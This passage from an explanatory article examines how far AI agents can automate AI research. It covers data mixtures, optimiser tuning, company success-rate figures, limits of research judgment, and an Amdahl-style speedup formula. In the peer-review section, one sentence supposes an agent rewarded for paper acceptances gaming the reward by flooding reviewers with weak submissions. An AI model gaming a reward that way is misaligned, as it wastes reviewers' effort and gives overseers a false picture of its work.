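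The gains held up outside the original tests. Anthropic found that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and made models behave more safely in Petri, a separate audit that uses longer conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the trained model came close to the released version on alignment tests.

Agents have made similar progress on choosing training data. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours to find the best mixture of data for a model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture led to an average score of 62.8%, compared with 58.8% for the best mixture people had found using more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The agent also found flaws in the benchmarks.

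These successes often come from refining known methods. Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, and told them that a better method existed. The winning changes improved the optimiser, the part of the training code that turns errors into parameter updates. Such work can be very useful, but the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth measuring.

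### What company figures show

AI companies already use agents throughout their research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

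People remain central to this process, according to OpenAI. Its September figures, reported by Help Net Security, show agents doing more at every stage of research but rarely doing high-level planning. The company's progress therefore doesn't show whether a loop can run without people. A researcher may have had to notice that a well-defined task was worth doing before an agent completed it.

Faster progress in the models would not show how much AI contributed to it, either. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, points out that estimating AI's contribution also requires estimating how much of the progress came from human researchers and from more computing power. Reports of agents' contributions also tend to focus on successes.

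### Will weak research judgment slow AI progress?

People disagree about how much agents' weakness on open-ended work matters. One reason to expect a slowdown is that agents get little feedback on their research judgment, and that feedback is slow and expensive. The verifier's law predicts slower progress on research judgment than on coding or mathematics.

Research attempts in the shadow evaluations cost up to $3,000 each. PAE made 4,096 attempts in one round on live websites, and that many research attempts would cost up to about $12 million, not counting GPUs. A leading company could afford this, but it would also need thousands of careful reviews by people who know each question well.

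Ordinary peer review is not a good substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. An agent rewarded for acceptances could also submit many weak papers and wait for a few to get through.

Agents may be able to learn research judgment from parts of the work that are easier to grade. In August, the AI company Inherent released Faraday, an agent that learned by recreating missing figures from published papers. According to *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Faraday has only 27 billion parameters but beats Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at this task, including on papers from fields it hadn't trained on.

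Inherent sees this as a step towards agents that can innovate. Recreating a figure requires choices about data and methods, but someone has already decided that the experiment was worth running. Chi and colleagues' benchmark leaves more decisions to the agent, and they designed its scores so they could be used as rewards for training agents. Each attempt takes at most sixteen hours and needs no human reviewer.

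AI reviewers could also supply the missing feedback. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' drafts, but the test included no good papers, and the reviewers may reject those too. If they do, there would be no generation-verification gap to learn from.

Skills learned on checkable work may also carry over to work that is hard to verify. Anthropic's August results show that a method found by raising one set of scores can work more widely, but they concern the method, not the agent's judgment. In the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 did the engineering well but still made poor research decisions, which is evidence against automatic transfer. More reasoning effort made agents more ambitious in *AI4AI-Bench*. In the shadow evaluations, it improved the writing and literature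 review but did not fix the main failures.

AI research might also speed up a great deal without agents that have good judgment. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If people keep a share $h$ of the work and agents do the rest $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

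$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

If people do a fifth of the work and agents do the rest ten times faster, research goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast the agents become, research can't go more than five times faster unless people also work faster or hand over more decisions.
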